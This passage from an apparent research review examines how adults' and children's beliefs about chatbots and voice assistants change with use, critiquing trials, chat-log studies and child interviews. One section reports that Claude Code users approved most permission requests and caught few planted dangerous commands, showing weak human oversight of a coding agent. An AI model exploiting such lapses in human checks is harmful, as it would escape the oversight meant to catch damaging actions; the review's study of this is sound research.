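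The word games provide a check on this, because few people can seriously think that a word puzzle is conscious. Players answered the same kinds of question about the games, and Guingrich and Graziano looked for the same links among them. The anthropomorphism these players reported gives an idea of how much of a chatbot's score comes from the questionnaire, or from people's willingness to go along with an odd question.

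Chatting with Replika had no significant overall effect on people's social health or relationships. But those who anthropomorphised it more also reported that it had more effect on how they got on with family and friends. Guingrich and Graziano propose that wanting company leads people to anthropomorphise the chatbot, which in turn leads it to affect their other relationships. One version of their measure of this effect used only its size, regardless of whether people said the chatbot had helped or harmed their relationships. The evidence for the second link is weaker than for the first, because participants reported the anthropomorphism and the effect on their relationships in the same surveys. Someone who liked Replika a lot might say both that it was humanlike and that it had made a difference to their life.

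The first survey left out the anthropomorphism questions because participants had not yet used the chatbot they would be rating. The results therefore can't show whether three weeks of using Replika made people see it as more like a person than they would have expected, since they might have held that view from the start. In an interview study of Replika users that Guingrich and Graziano cite, relationships with the chatbot took about a week of regular use to form, and the friend-or-tool ratings in Kirk's study had also settled by the first Friday. If most of the change happens in the first week, a study that first measures anthropomorphism on day 7 will miss it.

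Loneliness has no simple relation to how people respond to chatbots. In Kirk's study, participants with poorer social health at the start found the chatbot slightly less engaging than others did, but were more interested in AI companionship at the end. Guingrich and Graziano point out that lonely people may also distrust company, so their study measured the desire for company separately.

### Five days of advice

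A shorter study asked participants the same questions from the first conversation onward. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days, and analysed the answers of the 992 who finished. For a third of them, the chatbot had summaries of their previous conversations. For another third, it had a profile from a long questionnaire about their personality, work, politics and hobbies. The rest used a chatbot with neither, which started afresh each day.

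Participants felt closer to the chatbot over the five days. They measured this closeness by choosing among seven pictures of two circles, one for themselves and one for the AI, which overlapped by different amounts. Their choice moved toward more overlap by 0.15 of a step per day, or a little over half a step in total. They also rated the chatbot as more competent and more useful, and became slightly more willing to act on its advice. Their ratings of how appropriately it behaved stayed about the same.

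Ratings of closeness, competence and usefulness rose about as fast for people whose chatbot remembered nothing as for the others, so the rise can't have come from users noticing that the chatbot was getting to know them. Ratings of competence are beliefs about what the system can do, and they rose while the system stayed the same. Perhaps people got better at using it. The topic also changed each day, from describing an ideal relationship to planning a difficult conversation, and a chatbot may be more useful for the second task. Or people may have grown more confident in it without good reason. A participant who received bad relationship advice would seldom have found out within the week, and so had only a series of pleasant, sensible-sounding replies to judge by.

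Akbulut and colleagues included one test with right and wrong answers. After the last session, participants listed up to 20 uses for a paperclip. They earned ten cents for each physically possible use and a bonus if all their uses were possible. An assistant offered suggestions, some of them impossible. People whose chatbot had information about them accepted about as many impossible suggestions as the others did. The task measures overreliance directly, which is unusual in these studies, but participants did it only once, at the end, so it can't show whether five days of use had made them less careful.

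Participants were also more accepting after the study than before it of people sharing intimate information with AI, being friends with it, and seeking care or advice from it. Acceptance rose most for sharing intimate information, which participants had just spent five days doing. They may have been reluctant to call their own recent behaviour unacceptable, and the study had no comparison group that answered twice without using a chatbot in between. The questions also measured only what participants found acceptable, and a person can accept friendship with a chatbot while thinking that it feels nothing.

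Another question was worded differently before and after the study, which makes any change in the answers hard to interpret. Participants rated how comfortable they would be asking a chatbot for personal advice. The first version named ChatGPT and Gemini as examples, while the second was about the chatbot they had been talking to all week. Any rise could mean that they had become more comfortable with chatbots, or just that they preferred one they knew.

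Participants' own reports also missed some of what they did. Those whose chatbot remembered them described their conversations as no more intimate than other participants did, but when Akbulut and colleagues counted the pieces of personal information in the transcripts, the number rose faster in that group. The analysis was exploratory and the effect small, but the result is a reason to be careful with studies that rely only on questionnaires.

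### Expectations from another chatbot

In *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025), 303 people who already had a companion on Replika or Character.ai, an app where users talk to invented characters, answered questions about that companion. Then 110 of them talked to a plain chatbot once a week for four weeks and answered the same questions about the chatbot. It was called Study Bot and ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with a few sentences of instructions to be a companion, listen and keep its answers short.

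In the first weeks, participants saw Study Bot differently from their own companion, but from the third week their ratings of it moved towards those they had given their companion. Participants who rated their companion highly also tended to rate Study Bot highly. Seeing agency in the chatbot was associated with stronger attachment in all four weeks, while judging it to be intelligent or humanlike was not consistently associated with attachment.

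One reading is that people carry their idea of an AI companion over to a new chatbot. The new one doesn't fit that idea at first, but after two or three conversations they see it the same way as the old one. If so, using another product doesn't necessarily give people a fresh look at the technology. Someone who learned on Replika that a chatbot is a friend with moods may apply that idea to the next chatbot, even one built for something else.

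Other explanations are possible. From the second week on, Study Bot received the text of earlier conversations, so it did become more like a companion that knows its user. Participants had rated their own companion only once, before the four weeks began, and their view of it may have changed since then. Also, 26 of the 110 participants had left by the fourth week. If they were the ones who found Study Bot least like their companion, the average would have moved closer even if nobody had changed their mind.

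### Beliefs, feelings and knowledge

The four studies show fairly clearly that feelings towards a chatbot can change within days or weeks. They say much less about whether beliefs about it change, largely because of what the researchers asked and when:

| Study | Amount of use | Beliefs about the system that researchers measured | When they first asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 20 conversations in four weeks | Whether AI assistants are conscious, have feelings or know that they exist | After the last conversation |
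| Guingrich and Graziano | 21 days, at least ten minutes a day | Experience, agency, consciousness and human likeness | Day 7 |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Five conversations in five days | Competence and usefulness | After the first conversation |
| Hwang and colleagues | Four conversations in four weeks | Agency, experience, intelligence and human likeness | After the first conversation |

None of these studies tested whether participants knew how chatbots work, such as where a chatbot's answers come from, whether it learns from a conversation, or why it can give two different answers to the same question. Kirk et al. and Hwang et al. both write about users' "mental models", but they mean whether people see the chatbot as a friend, as conscious or as intelligent, which is only part of a mental model.

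The studies measured functional knowledge only incidentally. To make sure that participants had noticed the chatbot's memory, Kirk and colleagues asked them each week whether it seemed to remember previous conversations, which it did for half of them. Akbulut and colleagues asked at the end whether the chatbot seemed to know the participant, and people whose chatbot had a memory or a profile agreed more, by 0.8 and 0.9 points on a seven-point scale. So users could tell, on average, whether a chatbot had information about them, although the difference is modest for such a basic fact. Kirk and colleagues' weekly data could show whether people became more accurate about this over a month, which would bear directly on whether use corrects mistaken ideas.

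The conversations also gave participants little chance to correct a mistaken theory. Participants talked about wellbeing, relationships and whatever was on their minds, or heard the chatbot argue for a policy. Someone who thinks a chatbot looks up its answers in a database could have such conversations for a month without seeing an answer that contradicts the theory. A study of people who use a chatbot to write code, or to answer questions in a field they know well, would better test whether people learn from errors. The internet radio experiment by Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues is a better model for such a study than any in the table, because it scored people's predictions twice.

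### Paid use, dropout and short duration

The participants in these studies were paid to keep using a chatbot. Ordinarily, someone who finds a chatbot cold or useless stops using it, and so never learns whether their opinion would have changed. Payment removes this "hot-stove effect". In Kirk's study, participants earned £12 an hour and a bonus for each completed week, and the cold versions became more engaging over the month. Few people outside the study would have used those versions twenty times. Paid studies can therefore show how use affects people, but they are poor at showing which people keep using chatbots and what those people come to believe.

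Payment also kept dropout low, except among the companion users. In Kirk's month of conversations, 9 percent of participants dropped out, at similar rates for every version. In the five-day study, about 10 percent dropped out, at similar rates in each group. Akbulut and colleagues analysed only people who completed all five sessions, so the rise in closeness and competence can't have come from unhappy users dropping out. The rise could still be larger among people willing to finish than it would be among everyone who started.

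These studies involve little chatbot use. Twenty conversations of five to ten minutes add up to 100 to 200 minutes, which some people spend with a chatbot in a day. Few participants were new to chatbots. A third of those who signed up for Kirk's month of conversations had used AI for company or emotional support in the previous year, most of them with a general chatbot such as ChatGPT. Most people therefore already have an idea of what a chatbot is before a study's first session, and ideas they have held for two years may not change much in four weeks.

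The researchers also kept the chatbot the same throughout the month, which they had to do to attribute changes in people's ideas to use. The study therefore cannot show whether people notice when a real product changes and revise their ideas about it.

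## Records of real use over months and years

Records of ordinary use can cover the same people for years, though the product keeps changing. Companies store their users' conversations. Researchers have analysed some of these records directly, asked volunteers to donate others, and collected more through a public chat service.

Chat logs record how people phrase requests, whether they correct the chatbot or ask again, and whether they come back, but not what they believe. In *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT*, for example, the logs of 36 undergraduates show that students often rephrased a question after a bad answer instead of giving up. The logs would look the same whether a student thought the chatbot had misunderstood, as a person might, or knew that different words make a different reply likely. Logs also leave out most checking of answers, such as looking something up in a textbook,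 because it happens outside the chat.

Researchers can only learn how users feel or what they think by asking them. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) combined an automated analysis of over 3 million conversations with a survey of more than 4,000 users and a 28-day trial. The main studies of how individuals change over time didn't ask users how they think chatbots work, so any conclusion about those beliefs is inferred from behaviour.

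### Whether people change how they use a chatbot

In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed 11,905 people who used Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. The data came from Microsoft, where Tomlinson works. The data didn't mark anyone's first conversation, so they counted anyone who hadn't used Copilot from January to March as new. They sampled about 250 people for each number of active days from 1 to 49, plus a group with 50 or more. They compared the first quarter of each person's active days with the last.

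Individual Copilot users changed little. Their sentences, used as a measure of complexity, became 6 to 10 percent longer. The share of conversations in which Copilot completed the user's task rose by 0 to 2 percent. The number of different purposes and subjects they brought to it fell by about 10 to 30 percent.

The changes across all Copilot users were about three times as large. Over the six months, simple factual questions fell from 62.4 to 49.2 percent of conversations, while requests to write something rose from 6.1 to 11.6 percent. These changes came mainly from newcomers, who used Copilot differently from earlier users, so the totals alone don't show that people were learning to do more with the chatbot.

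The differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large as the changes within individuals. Heavy users wrote more complex messages and brought more professional tasks from early on. A survey comparing the two groups would have found a large gap that experience had not caused. The surveys that compared daily AI users with everyone else could not rule out the same explanation for their results.

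The measure of task completion is weak. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged whether Copilot had completed each task, and two people who judged a sample agreed on only 62 percent of the sample. In a second dataset, most of the conversations that the model labeled incomplete had no definite task, such as one in which the user typed only "Hi". A higher completion rate may therefore mean that people made clearer requests, not that they got better answers. The averages could also hide changes in opposite directions among different people.

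If users had learned a lot about what Copilot does well and badly, their requests should have changed more than this, so the result is some evidence against rapid gains in functional knowledge. It is weaker evidence about mechanism knowledge, because a person can adopt a better explanation of where the answers come from and keep typing the same questions. The narrower range of purposes is also ambiguous. Users may have found out what Copilot was good for and kept to it, or dropped a purpose after one bad answer, as in the hot-stove effect.

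### Whether early habits persist

People also seem to settle quickly on a way of phrasing requests. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, analysed 139,535 sessions from 7,955 users of WildChat, which gave people free access to OpenAI's models in return for their chats. Their data separates the task in a session's first message, such as a Python program or a school email, from the wording around it, such as "please" or "I need". They measured how similar this wording was from one session to the next.

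Regular users kept bringing new kinds of task but seldom phrased their requests in new ways. Zhu and colleagues estimated from fitted curves that the average regular user had brought about 14 kinds of task by the twentieth session but had phrased them in only three or four ways. The user had already tried about two of those ways by the fifth session.

Early wording also predicted later wording. Users who wrote "please" in one of their first five sessions used it in 29 percent of later ones, compared with 2.5 percent for other users. For each of the 13 words and phrases studied, users who wrote it early were 5.7 to 49 times as likely as others to use it later. For the letter "b", which served as a rough baseline, the ratio was 2.2.

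The researchers call this priming, which suggests that the early sessions shaped the later ones. But a polite person will write "please" in both without one causing the other. To allow for this, the researchers used a statistical model that gives each user a general tendency to use each word. The model doesn't solve the problem, because each user either wrote the word early or didn't, so it never compares the same person with and without the early use. The researchers acknowledge that their data cannot support causal claims. There is much better evidence that habits persist than that the first few sessions create them.

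With experience, each person's wording became more uniform, but different people's wordings stayed about as far apart as before. If everyone were learning the same lessons about how chatbots respond, their wording might converge, although several styles may work equally well. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people stop experimenting because a chatbot gives a passable answer to almost any request, so users get no sign that another wording would have worked better. Hogarth and colleagues describe this kind of poor feedback.

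People may start experimenting again when the product visibly changes. When 246 users moved from GPT-3.5 to the newer GPT-4, their wording differed much more from their last few GPT-3.5 sessions than those sessions had differed from one another. They may have been exploring what the new model could do, or they may have switched because they had a new kind of task, since people also worded requests differently for different tasks. Requests for social and emotional support had the most distinctive wording, which fits Viana and colleagues' finding that the same person can treat a chatbot as a tool at one moment and as something like a person at another.

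WildChat's users are not typical, since Hicke and Tomlinson found that they most resembled Copilot's heaviest users. WildChat also identifies people only by internet address, which several people may share. In both datasets individuals changed less than the population did. But the narrowing of purposes seen in Copilot did not appear in WildChat, where light and moderate users brought a wider range of purposes over time.

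### Three years of donated conversations

For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) asked people to request their ChatGPT histories from OpenAI and donate them. They received 825,000 exchanges, each a message and its reply, from 300 people. The histories run from December 2022 to January 2026, and the average participant had been active for about two years. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to classify the conversations.

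The participants used ChatGPT for a wider range of topics over time. An index of how many topics each person raised, and how evenly their conversations were spread across them, rose from about 1.0 in May 2024 to 1.7 by mid-2025. If the researchers calculated it with natural logarithms, as is usual, this is equivalent to going from about three equally common topics to between five and six. Conversations with GPT-4o were less often about programming than those with GPT-3.5, and more often about health, mental health and role-play.

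Karnam and colleagues suggest that the wider range of topics may reflect growing trust. But a person could also ask about a rash because they can't get a doctor's appointment. People who chat more in a month will also tend to raise more topics. The figures are arranged by calendar date rather than by how long each person had used the chatbot, so the early months include only the participants who had already joined.

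The study also found that in 20 to 30 percent of exchanges, participants addressed ChatGPT as they might address a person. This share showed no lasting rise or fall over the period. The share of exchanges in which ChatGPT presented itself in a humanlike way, for example by writing "I am glad", rose from 30 to around 60 percent after mid-2024.

This is weak evidence that beliefs about ChatGPT's mind stayed the same. About 72 percent of the messages classed as humanlike address qualified because they contained words such as "you" or "your", which are hard to avoid in requests like "can you shorten this?" Politeness and slang also counted, so the graduate student who thanked a chatbot while calling it a mathematical framework would have scored high on this measure.

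The share of participants who used ChatGPT as a companion at least once a month rose from around 40 percent in May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, to nearly 70 percent by mid-2025. Companion use also rose as a share of each person's exchanges, but by less, from 5.7 to 9.1 percent. Most companion conversations were about role-play or mental health.

Changes in the product may also explain some of this increase. Companion use made up 35 percent of spoken exchanges and 14 percent of the others, and voice features improved during this period. The classifier also read ChatGPT's replies, so warmer replies could have made an exchange look more like companion use even if the user wrote the same words as before. In a small sample, the classifier's relationship label matched that of human judges 72 percent of the time.

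A similar problem affects the finding that participants increasingly followed ChatGPT's suggestions about what to discuss next. The share of conversations in which they did so at least once rose from about 11 percent before GPT-4o to almost 50 percent after it. But ChatGPT also began to make more suggestions. Participants took up about 43 percent of all suggestions over the whole period, and one would need to know how that rate changed to tell whether people became more willing to follow them.

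### What people post about ChatGPT

*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) provides another three-year record, drawn from 137,154 public posts by 89,346 people on the main Reddit forum about ChatGPT from December 2022 to November 2025. That is about 1.5 posts per person, so the study can't follow individuals over time. It shows what a changing group of enthusiasts and complainers chose to post about.

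Forum users gradually came to treat ChatGPT as an ordinary product. Requests for guidance, including questions about how to use it, fell from 61 percent of requests for help in January 2023 to 26 percent in November 2025, while posts about it not working as expected rose from 17 to 32 percent. Dai and colleagues take this to mean that users had formed firmer expectations. Such disappointments can correct users' mistaken ideas about the chatbot, unless they blame the latest update instead.

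Discussion of how language models represent knowledge also declined, as did comparisons with Google search. The researchers think it more likely that people stopped discussing how ChatGPT works because they no longer cared than because they understood it. This fits the surveys, in which regular users knew little more than other people about how chatbots produce answers.

Posts about emotional attachment and about using ChatGPT for therapy began to rise around the release of GPT-4o. Posts about AI sentience began to rise a little later, around the release of a new voice mode. These dates are less precise than they look, because the method could place a change in trend only at product releases that the researchers had chosen in advance. OpenAI had also introduced a memory feature the month before GPT-4o. Still, randomised evidence that a warmer chatbot increases attachment makes it plausible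 that the product contributed.

The posts are a poor guide to how common attachment is. Dai and colleagues cite an OpenAI study in which only 1.9 percent of ChatGPT messages were about companionship or social and emotional matters. Yet when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, at least 30 percent of the complaints on the forum in the following week involved emotional engagement. Few messages were of this kind, but the people who wrote them may have cared a great deal. More posts about sentience also don't necessarily mean that more people believe AI is sentient. In the Sentience Institute's surveys, about the same share of US adults thought sentient AI already existed in 2024 as in 2021.

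### Longer use, success and the people who leave

For its March *Economic Index* report, Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations with its chatbot, Claude, from a week in February 2026. People who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely than newer users to have a successful conversation. The gap was about 3 points when the company compared people doing the same kind of task, and 4 points when it also accounted for the model, the country and the type of use.

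The company suggests that people may learn by doing, an explanation that would suit its commercial interest in keeping customers. Claude also judged which conversations were successful. But the company acknowledges that early users may have been different from the start, and that the data exclude people who signed up a year earlier and then left.

An invented example shows how much those missing people could matter. Suppose 100 people sign up and use Claude for the same kind of task. Fifty succeed 80 percent of the time and the other fifty 60 percent of the time, so the average is 70 percent. Over six months, 30 people in the second group quit, and nobody improves. The average for the 70 who remain is (50 × 80 + 20 × 60)/70, or about 74 percent. If a new group like the original 100 then signs up, the remaining users will average about 4 points higher than the new ones, even though they have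 learned nothing.

Some evidence suggests that less successful users give up sooner. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. When a session ran into trouble, people who seemed to be novices at the task abandoned it 19 percent of the time, compared with 5 to 7 percent for everyone else. These figures are for abandoned sessions, but people who often abandon sessions seem more likely to stop using the product too.

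In the same records, 15 percent of novices' sessions ended in success backed by evidence such as passing tests, compared with 28 to 33 percent for people with at least intermediate knowledge of the task. This may be because people who know a subject notice more of the agent's mistakes. However, Claude judged both success and users' expertise from the same transcripts, and it rated expertise partly by whether users corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. A session that went well could therefore have made its user look more expert.

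The Copilot study is a better test of learning because it compared the same people over time, and it found hardly any improvement in task completion. But it covered only six months of use of an older product, and its measure of success was poor. Learning may explain some of Anthropic's 3 to 5 points, but neither study shows how much.

People leaving could also distort a comparison of beliefs, in either direction. If they leave because they catch a chatbot inventing things, a larger share of those who remain won't have noticed this. But the remaining users will have more accurate ideas if the others left because they had expected a search engine and were disappointed. The records in *Bowling with ChatGPT* are especially selective, because people needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity to take part.

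### Supervising a coding agent

Data from Claude Code show more directly how people supervise an AI system. At the time of Anthropic's first study, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default, but users could let it proceed without asking. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions of experience approved all actions automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent for those with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people who had used it around ten times.

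Anthropic sees this as a change of strategy, in which people stop approving every step and instead watch the work and step in when necessary. That can be sensible when the program's output is easy to test. But people who approve everything in advance have to interrupt the program to stop a bad action, instead of refusing permission. Interruptions could therefore rise even if people were catching fewer mistakes overall. Some interruptions also had little to do with mistakes, since 17 percent of them happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

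The company mentions two other explanations, that experienced users may take on harder tasks and that the default settings push beginners towards approving each step. The most experienced users also used the agent unusually often. The approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day or more. These users may have been more willing than others from the start to let the agent run.

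Six months later, Anthropic described its users as less careful. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of permission requests, and suggests that many were clicking without reading. In the company's experiment, paid testers stopped only 13.6 percent of planted dangerous commands. But users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented for approval. They may have paid more attention to plans because a plan is easier to judge than a single command, or because most of the commands were harmless.

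Anthropic used both accounts to argue for fewer permission requests. In February it said that experienced users actively watched the agent, and it advised against rules requiring people to approve every action. In August it said that approving requests can become a habit, and announced that an automated check some users had already turned on would become the default. Both accounts may be partly true, but Anthropic sells a product that gets more done when people interrupt it less. Its records show how often people approved actions and interrupted the agent, but not how often those decisions were right.

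The records also can't show what users thought of the agent. A programmer may approve everything because they believe the agent is reliable, because the requests are annoying, or because they keep a backup and can undo any damage. Only the first reason is trust in the agent, and that trust may or may not be justified. Later records will be even harder to interpret because, from 14 August 2026, new sessions on most individual and team plans used the automated check unless the user had chosen otherwise. A session without manual approval may therefore reflect only the default setting.

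## Studies of children with voice assistants and chatbots

Children form ideas about talking machines while they are still learning what separates living things from objects. A six-year-old who thinks a smart speaker has feelings may stop believing this within a few years without learning anything about smart speakers, because older children attribute feelings to fewer things in general. Researchers therefore have to separate the effects of experience from those of growing up to tell whether using a device corrects children's ideas about it. Most of the larger studies are also of voice assistants, such as Alexa, from before they ran on large language models.

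### How researchers ask children

Flanagan, Wong and Kushnir (2023), in *The minds of machines*, interviewed 127 US children aged 4 to 11 about an Alexa speaker, a Roomba (a robot vacuum cleaner) and Nao, a small humanoid robot. The children watched a roughly 20-second video of each and then answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether Alexa has feelings like happy and sad. Those who said yes chose between "a little bit", "a medium amount" and "a lot", so scores ran from 0 for "no" to 3 for "a lot". The children answered in the same way when asked whether it was okay to hit the device or yell at it. They also looked at pictures of a person and a computer and chose which one the device was more like.

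Splitting each question in two means a four-year-old doesn't have to use a long scale. But a child with no opinion still has to say yes or no, and young children tend to say yes to adults. This could inflate the youngest children's scores and make the decline with age look steeper than it is.

In 2022, for *Alexa doesn't have that many feelings*, Andries and Robertson (2023) gave a questionnaire to 166 Scottish children aged 8 to 11 and interviewed 28 children aged 6 to 11, mostly in groups of three. When they asked whether a smart speaker has feelings, 28 percent of the children said yes, 35 percent said no and 37 percent said maybe, an answer that a yes-or-no question would not have allowed.

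Questions about fair treatment are hard to interpret because children can give the same answer for different reasons. One ten-year-old told Flanagan and colleagues that yelling at a device was wrong because its microphone might break, and another said the robot would feel sad. In Scotland, 55 percent of the children thought it unacceptable to throw away a broken smart speaker. Some children interviewed were attached to their speakers, including a girl who suggested a gravestone in the garden, but many worried about waste.

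Other researchers infer what children think from what they do. Kosoy and colleagues let children ask ChatGPT their own questions, including "Are you alive?", "Are you lying?" and "Be honest, are you a human?" Children who ask such questions probably haven't made up their minds about ChatGPT. In *Children's Mental Models of AI Reasoning* (2025), Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues asked eight children to design puzzles that would be easy for them but hard for AI. A seven-year-old drew one that required making a circle out of square pixels, and a nine-year-old asked how to start a relationship, with "fight" and "walk away" among the possible answers. These puzzles show where the children expected AI to fail, a kind of functional knowledge that questions about feelings don't cover.

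### Not alive, but with feelings

A child may say that a smart speaker is not alive but can get upset. This seems contradictory to adults because everything else they know of that has feelings is alive. The child may have noticed that the speaker talks and answers but never eats, and reported both facts, or may be using words for feelings to describe behaviour. Some of the Scottish children thought that Alexa sang "Happy Birthday" because it was happy, and that it went silent after someone shouted at it because it was sulking.

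The children in the US interviews seem to have thought of Alexa's feelings as separate from a body. Those who said Alexa could get upset also tended to say it could think, but were not especially likely to say it could feel hungry or ticklish. For the humanoid robot, the belief that it could get upset was linked mainly to the belief that it could feel hunger and pain. Flanagan told Duke University that young children think Alexa has "emotions and a mind" even though it has no body.

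The psychologist Peter Kahn and colleagues have proposed that children who grow up with such machines place them in a new category, between living and not living. Festerling, Siraj and Malmberg (2022), in *Exploring children's exposure to voice assistants and their ontological conceptualizations of life*, explain that children would come to see a machine "as a unified entity" rather than just a mixture of properties. Similarly, someone who has just learned about bats may think of them as part bird and part mouse, but later sees them as their own kind of animal. Severson and Carlson take a related view, that children's mixed answers about machines reflect a stable way of thinking and not a confusion they will outgrow.

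Children's mixed answers are well documented. Festerling and colleagues cite Xu and Warschauer, who found that children attributed both animate and inanimate properties to voice assistants. They also cite an experiment by van Straten and others in which children placed a robot somewhere between humans and computers even after being told that it lacked human psychological capacities. But a child who is confused, or who judges each property separately, would also give mixed answers. Adults give mixed answers too, for example when they rate ChatGPT far higher for intelligence than for experience. In Scotland, 82 percent of the children classed technology like Alexa as "artificial intelligence" rather than as human, animal, object or "other". This could mean that they see it as a new category, or just that they knew the name.

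Festerling and colleagues' own results only partly fit the proposal. They surveyed 143 US children aged 7 to 11, who looked at pictures of nine things, including people, cats, dolls and voice assistants, and ticked the ones they thought had each of 15 qualities. On average, the children gave voice assistants 1.9 of the five qualities related to intelligence, 0.8 of the five related to psychology, such as feeling happy or sad, and 0.3 of the five related to life. So most thought voice assistants were fairly clever but not alive, and had few feelings. They rated smartphones and desktop computers similarly, though slightly higher for intelligence, so having a voice doesn't seem to have made children put the assistants in a separate category.

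Children who attributed more psychological qualities to voice assistants also tended to attribute more signs of life to them, with a correlation of 0.44. The correlation between attributing intelligence and attributing life was only 0.18. These children could apparently imagine an intelligent thing that wasn't alive more easily than a lifeless thing with feelings.

However, the quality of this survey's data is a weakness. The researchers recruited families through an online marketplace for small paid tasks and had to discard 137 of 280 responses. Even in the responses they kept, children ticked an average of only 3.7 of the five signs of life for people: being alive, growing, needing food or water, moving, and dying when old. Children of seven and over know that people need food, so some of them must have answered carelessly or misunderstood the task.

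### What children stop believing as they get older

In Flanagan and colleagues' interviews, older children gave all three devices lower scores than younger children did. Scores for mental abilities, such as thinking and knowing good from bad, fell by 0.16 points per year of age, and scores for deserving good treatment fell by 0.14. Between the ages of 4 and 11, each of these scores fell by about one point in total on the three-point scale. Scores for experiences such as hunger, pain and fear fell by roughly 0.2 points per year.

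Yet the children's answers about whether each device was more like a person or a computer did not change significantly with age. On a scale from 0 (a lot like a computer) to 5 (a lot like a person), Alexa averaged 1.1. The youngest children already thought of it as something like a computer, but they differed from the older ones in what they thought such a device could do.

The children also disagreed about whether a machine can depart from its programming. When the interviewers described Alexa doing something harmless that someone had programmed it to do, 58 percent of the children said it could have chosen otherwise. When something Alexa said made a person cry, 24 percent thought it had done so on purpose, but 79 percent thought it could have chosen not to. Older children were less likely to think Alexa had a choice in either case, and by age ten most no longer leaned towards saying that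 a device could have avoided the harm.

Andries and Robertson cite an earlier study by Girouard-Hallam and others in which older children were also less likely to attribute social and emotional qualities to voice assistants. The pattern by age was less consistent in their own questionnaire. Nine- and ten-year-olds were the most likely to be unsure whether a smart speaker has feelings, while eight- and eleven-year-olds most often answered no. In the interviews, though, the younger children were again more willing to talk about Alexa's emotions.

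Children don't seem to lower their opinion of the machines' intelligence in the same way. In the US survey, 9- to 11-year-olds credited voice assistants with more intelligence than 7- and 8-year-olds did. In Scotland, 79 percent of the children said Alexa was smart, and the 11-year-olds were the most likely to say so even though they knew it was not always right. The US survey asked about abilities such as calculating, learning and remembering, whereas Flanagan and colleagues asked about thinking and moral knowledge. Older children may have learned that a machine can do a sum without thinking about it as a person would.

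Andries and Robertson conclude that children overestimate how intelligent smart speakers are. The children's use of the word "smart" does not clearly support this. The children they interviewed mostly meant that Alexa could produce a lot of facts quickly, which is true, and they ranked it above children and below scientists. The belief that Alexa always gives correct information is more clearly a mistake. Thirty-five percent of the children held it, and the share was highest among the youngest, at 40 percent.

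Children's trust in voice assistants depends on the subject as well as on the child's age. In *Children's Trust in and Learning From Voice Assistants*, Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch (2022) compared children's trust in statements from an unfamiliar voice assistant and from a person. According to Flanagan and colleagues' summary, younger children trusted a voice assistant for personal information as well as for facts. Older children were apparently better calibrated, since a new device may provide general facts but lack information about a particular person. Younger children's trust could be justified with a chatbot that stores a profile of its user.

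### What children make of chatbots

Kosoy and colleagues questioned two small groups of children aged 5 to 12, who used ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E at museums in the San Francisco Bay Area. In the first group, 13 of 18 children said AI is not a person and 12 said it can't get upset, but half thought it can think for itself. Eight said they had played with AI, but only three said they knew what it is.

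The 15 children in the second group answered questions before and after using the two programs. The share who said AI can get upset fell from 60 to 33 percent, and the share who said it has feelings fell from 47 to 33 percent. Some children skipped the later questions. Judging from the percentages, about 12 answered them, so the number who said AI can get upset would have fallen from nine to four.

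Even if the change was real, the children may have learned it from what chatbots said about themselves rather than worked it out on their own. In 2023, ChatGPT usually answered questions about its feelings by saying that it was an AI and had none. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (Jayathilake and Ma, 2026), a review of 35 studies of people under 18, reports that some children learned to recognise and even predict such disclaimers. If children believe what a chatbot tells them about itself, one that claims to have emotions could lead them to think it does. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, adults who used a warm chatbot for a month were more inclined afterwards to think AI is conscious than those who used a cold one.

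Children gave much more humanlike answers about a cartoon character. Kim, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot*, had 23 children aged 5 and 6 make up stories with Fluffo, an animated red panda whose words came from GPT-4. Afterwards, the children answered five yes-or-no questions about each of several kinds of ability. Here are the average scores out of five for Fluffo and for the child's parent:

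| Kind of ability | Fluffo | Parent |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing, such as understanding and learning | 4.4 | 4.9 |
| Perceiving, such as seeing and hearing | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Imagining, such as pretending and joking | 3.7 | 4.6 |
| Feeling, such as being happy or sad | 3.6 | 4.9 |

Some of these answers are partly right, since the system did pick up the children's speech. But the researchers had introduced Fluffo as a character who lived in the nearby mountains. A child who says that Fluffo can be sad may be talking about the panda in the story, not the software, just as a child can say that Peter Rabbit was frightened. Kosoy's children were asked about AI in general and were older on average, so comparing the two studies can't show how much the panda character affected the children's answers.

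Kim and colleagues also measured blood flow in the front of the brain in 18 of the children. When the children were alone with Fluffo, those who thought it could see and hear had more activity than the others in a region that people use to work out what someone else is thinking. When a parent joined in, the same children had less activity there than the others. Perhaps the parent helped them make sense of Fluffo, but the joint session always came last, so they may just have got used to it.

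Dangol and colleagues asked children how AI works rather than what it feels. At a university open day, 106 children in grades 3 to 8 (about 8 to 14 years old) solved puzzles by finding the rule behind a pattern of coloured squares. They then wrote whether they thought AI could solve such puzzles, and how. AI could solve them, since an OpenAI model had scored 87.5 percent on puzzles of this kind in December 2024.

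Of the children, 32 percent treated the ability as inherent to AI. One fourth-grader wrote "Because they are robots", and others pointed to its speed. Another 36 percent wrote that AI learns patterns from data or improves with practice. The remaining 32 percent thought it applies rules or knowledge that people have given it, and some of these children thought it would find the answer on the web.

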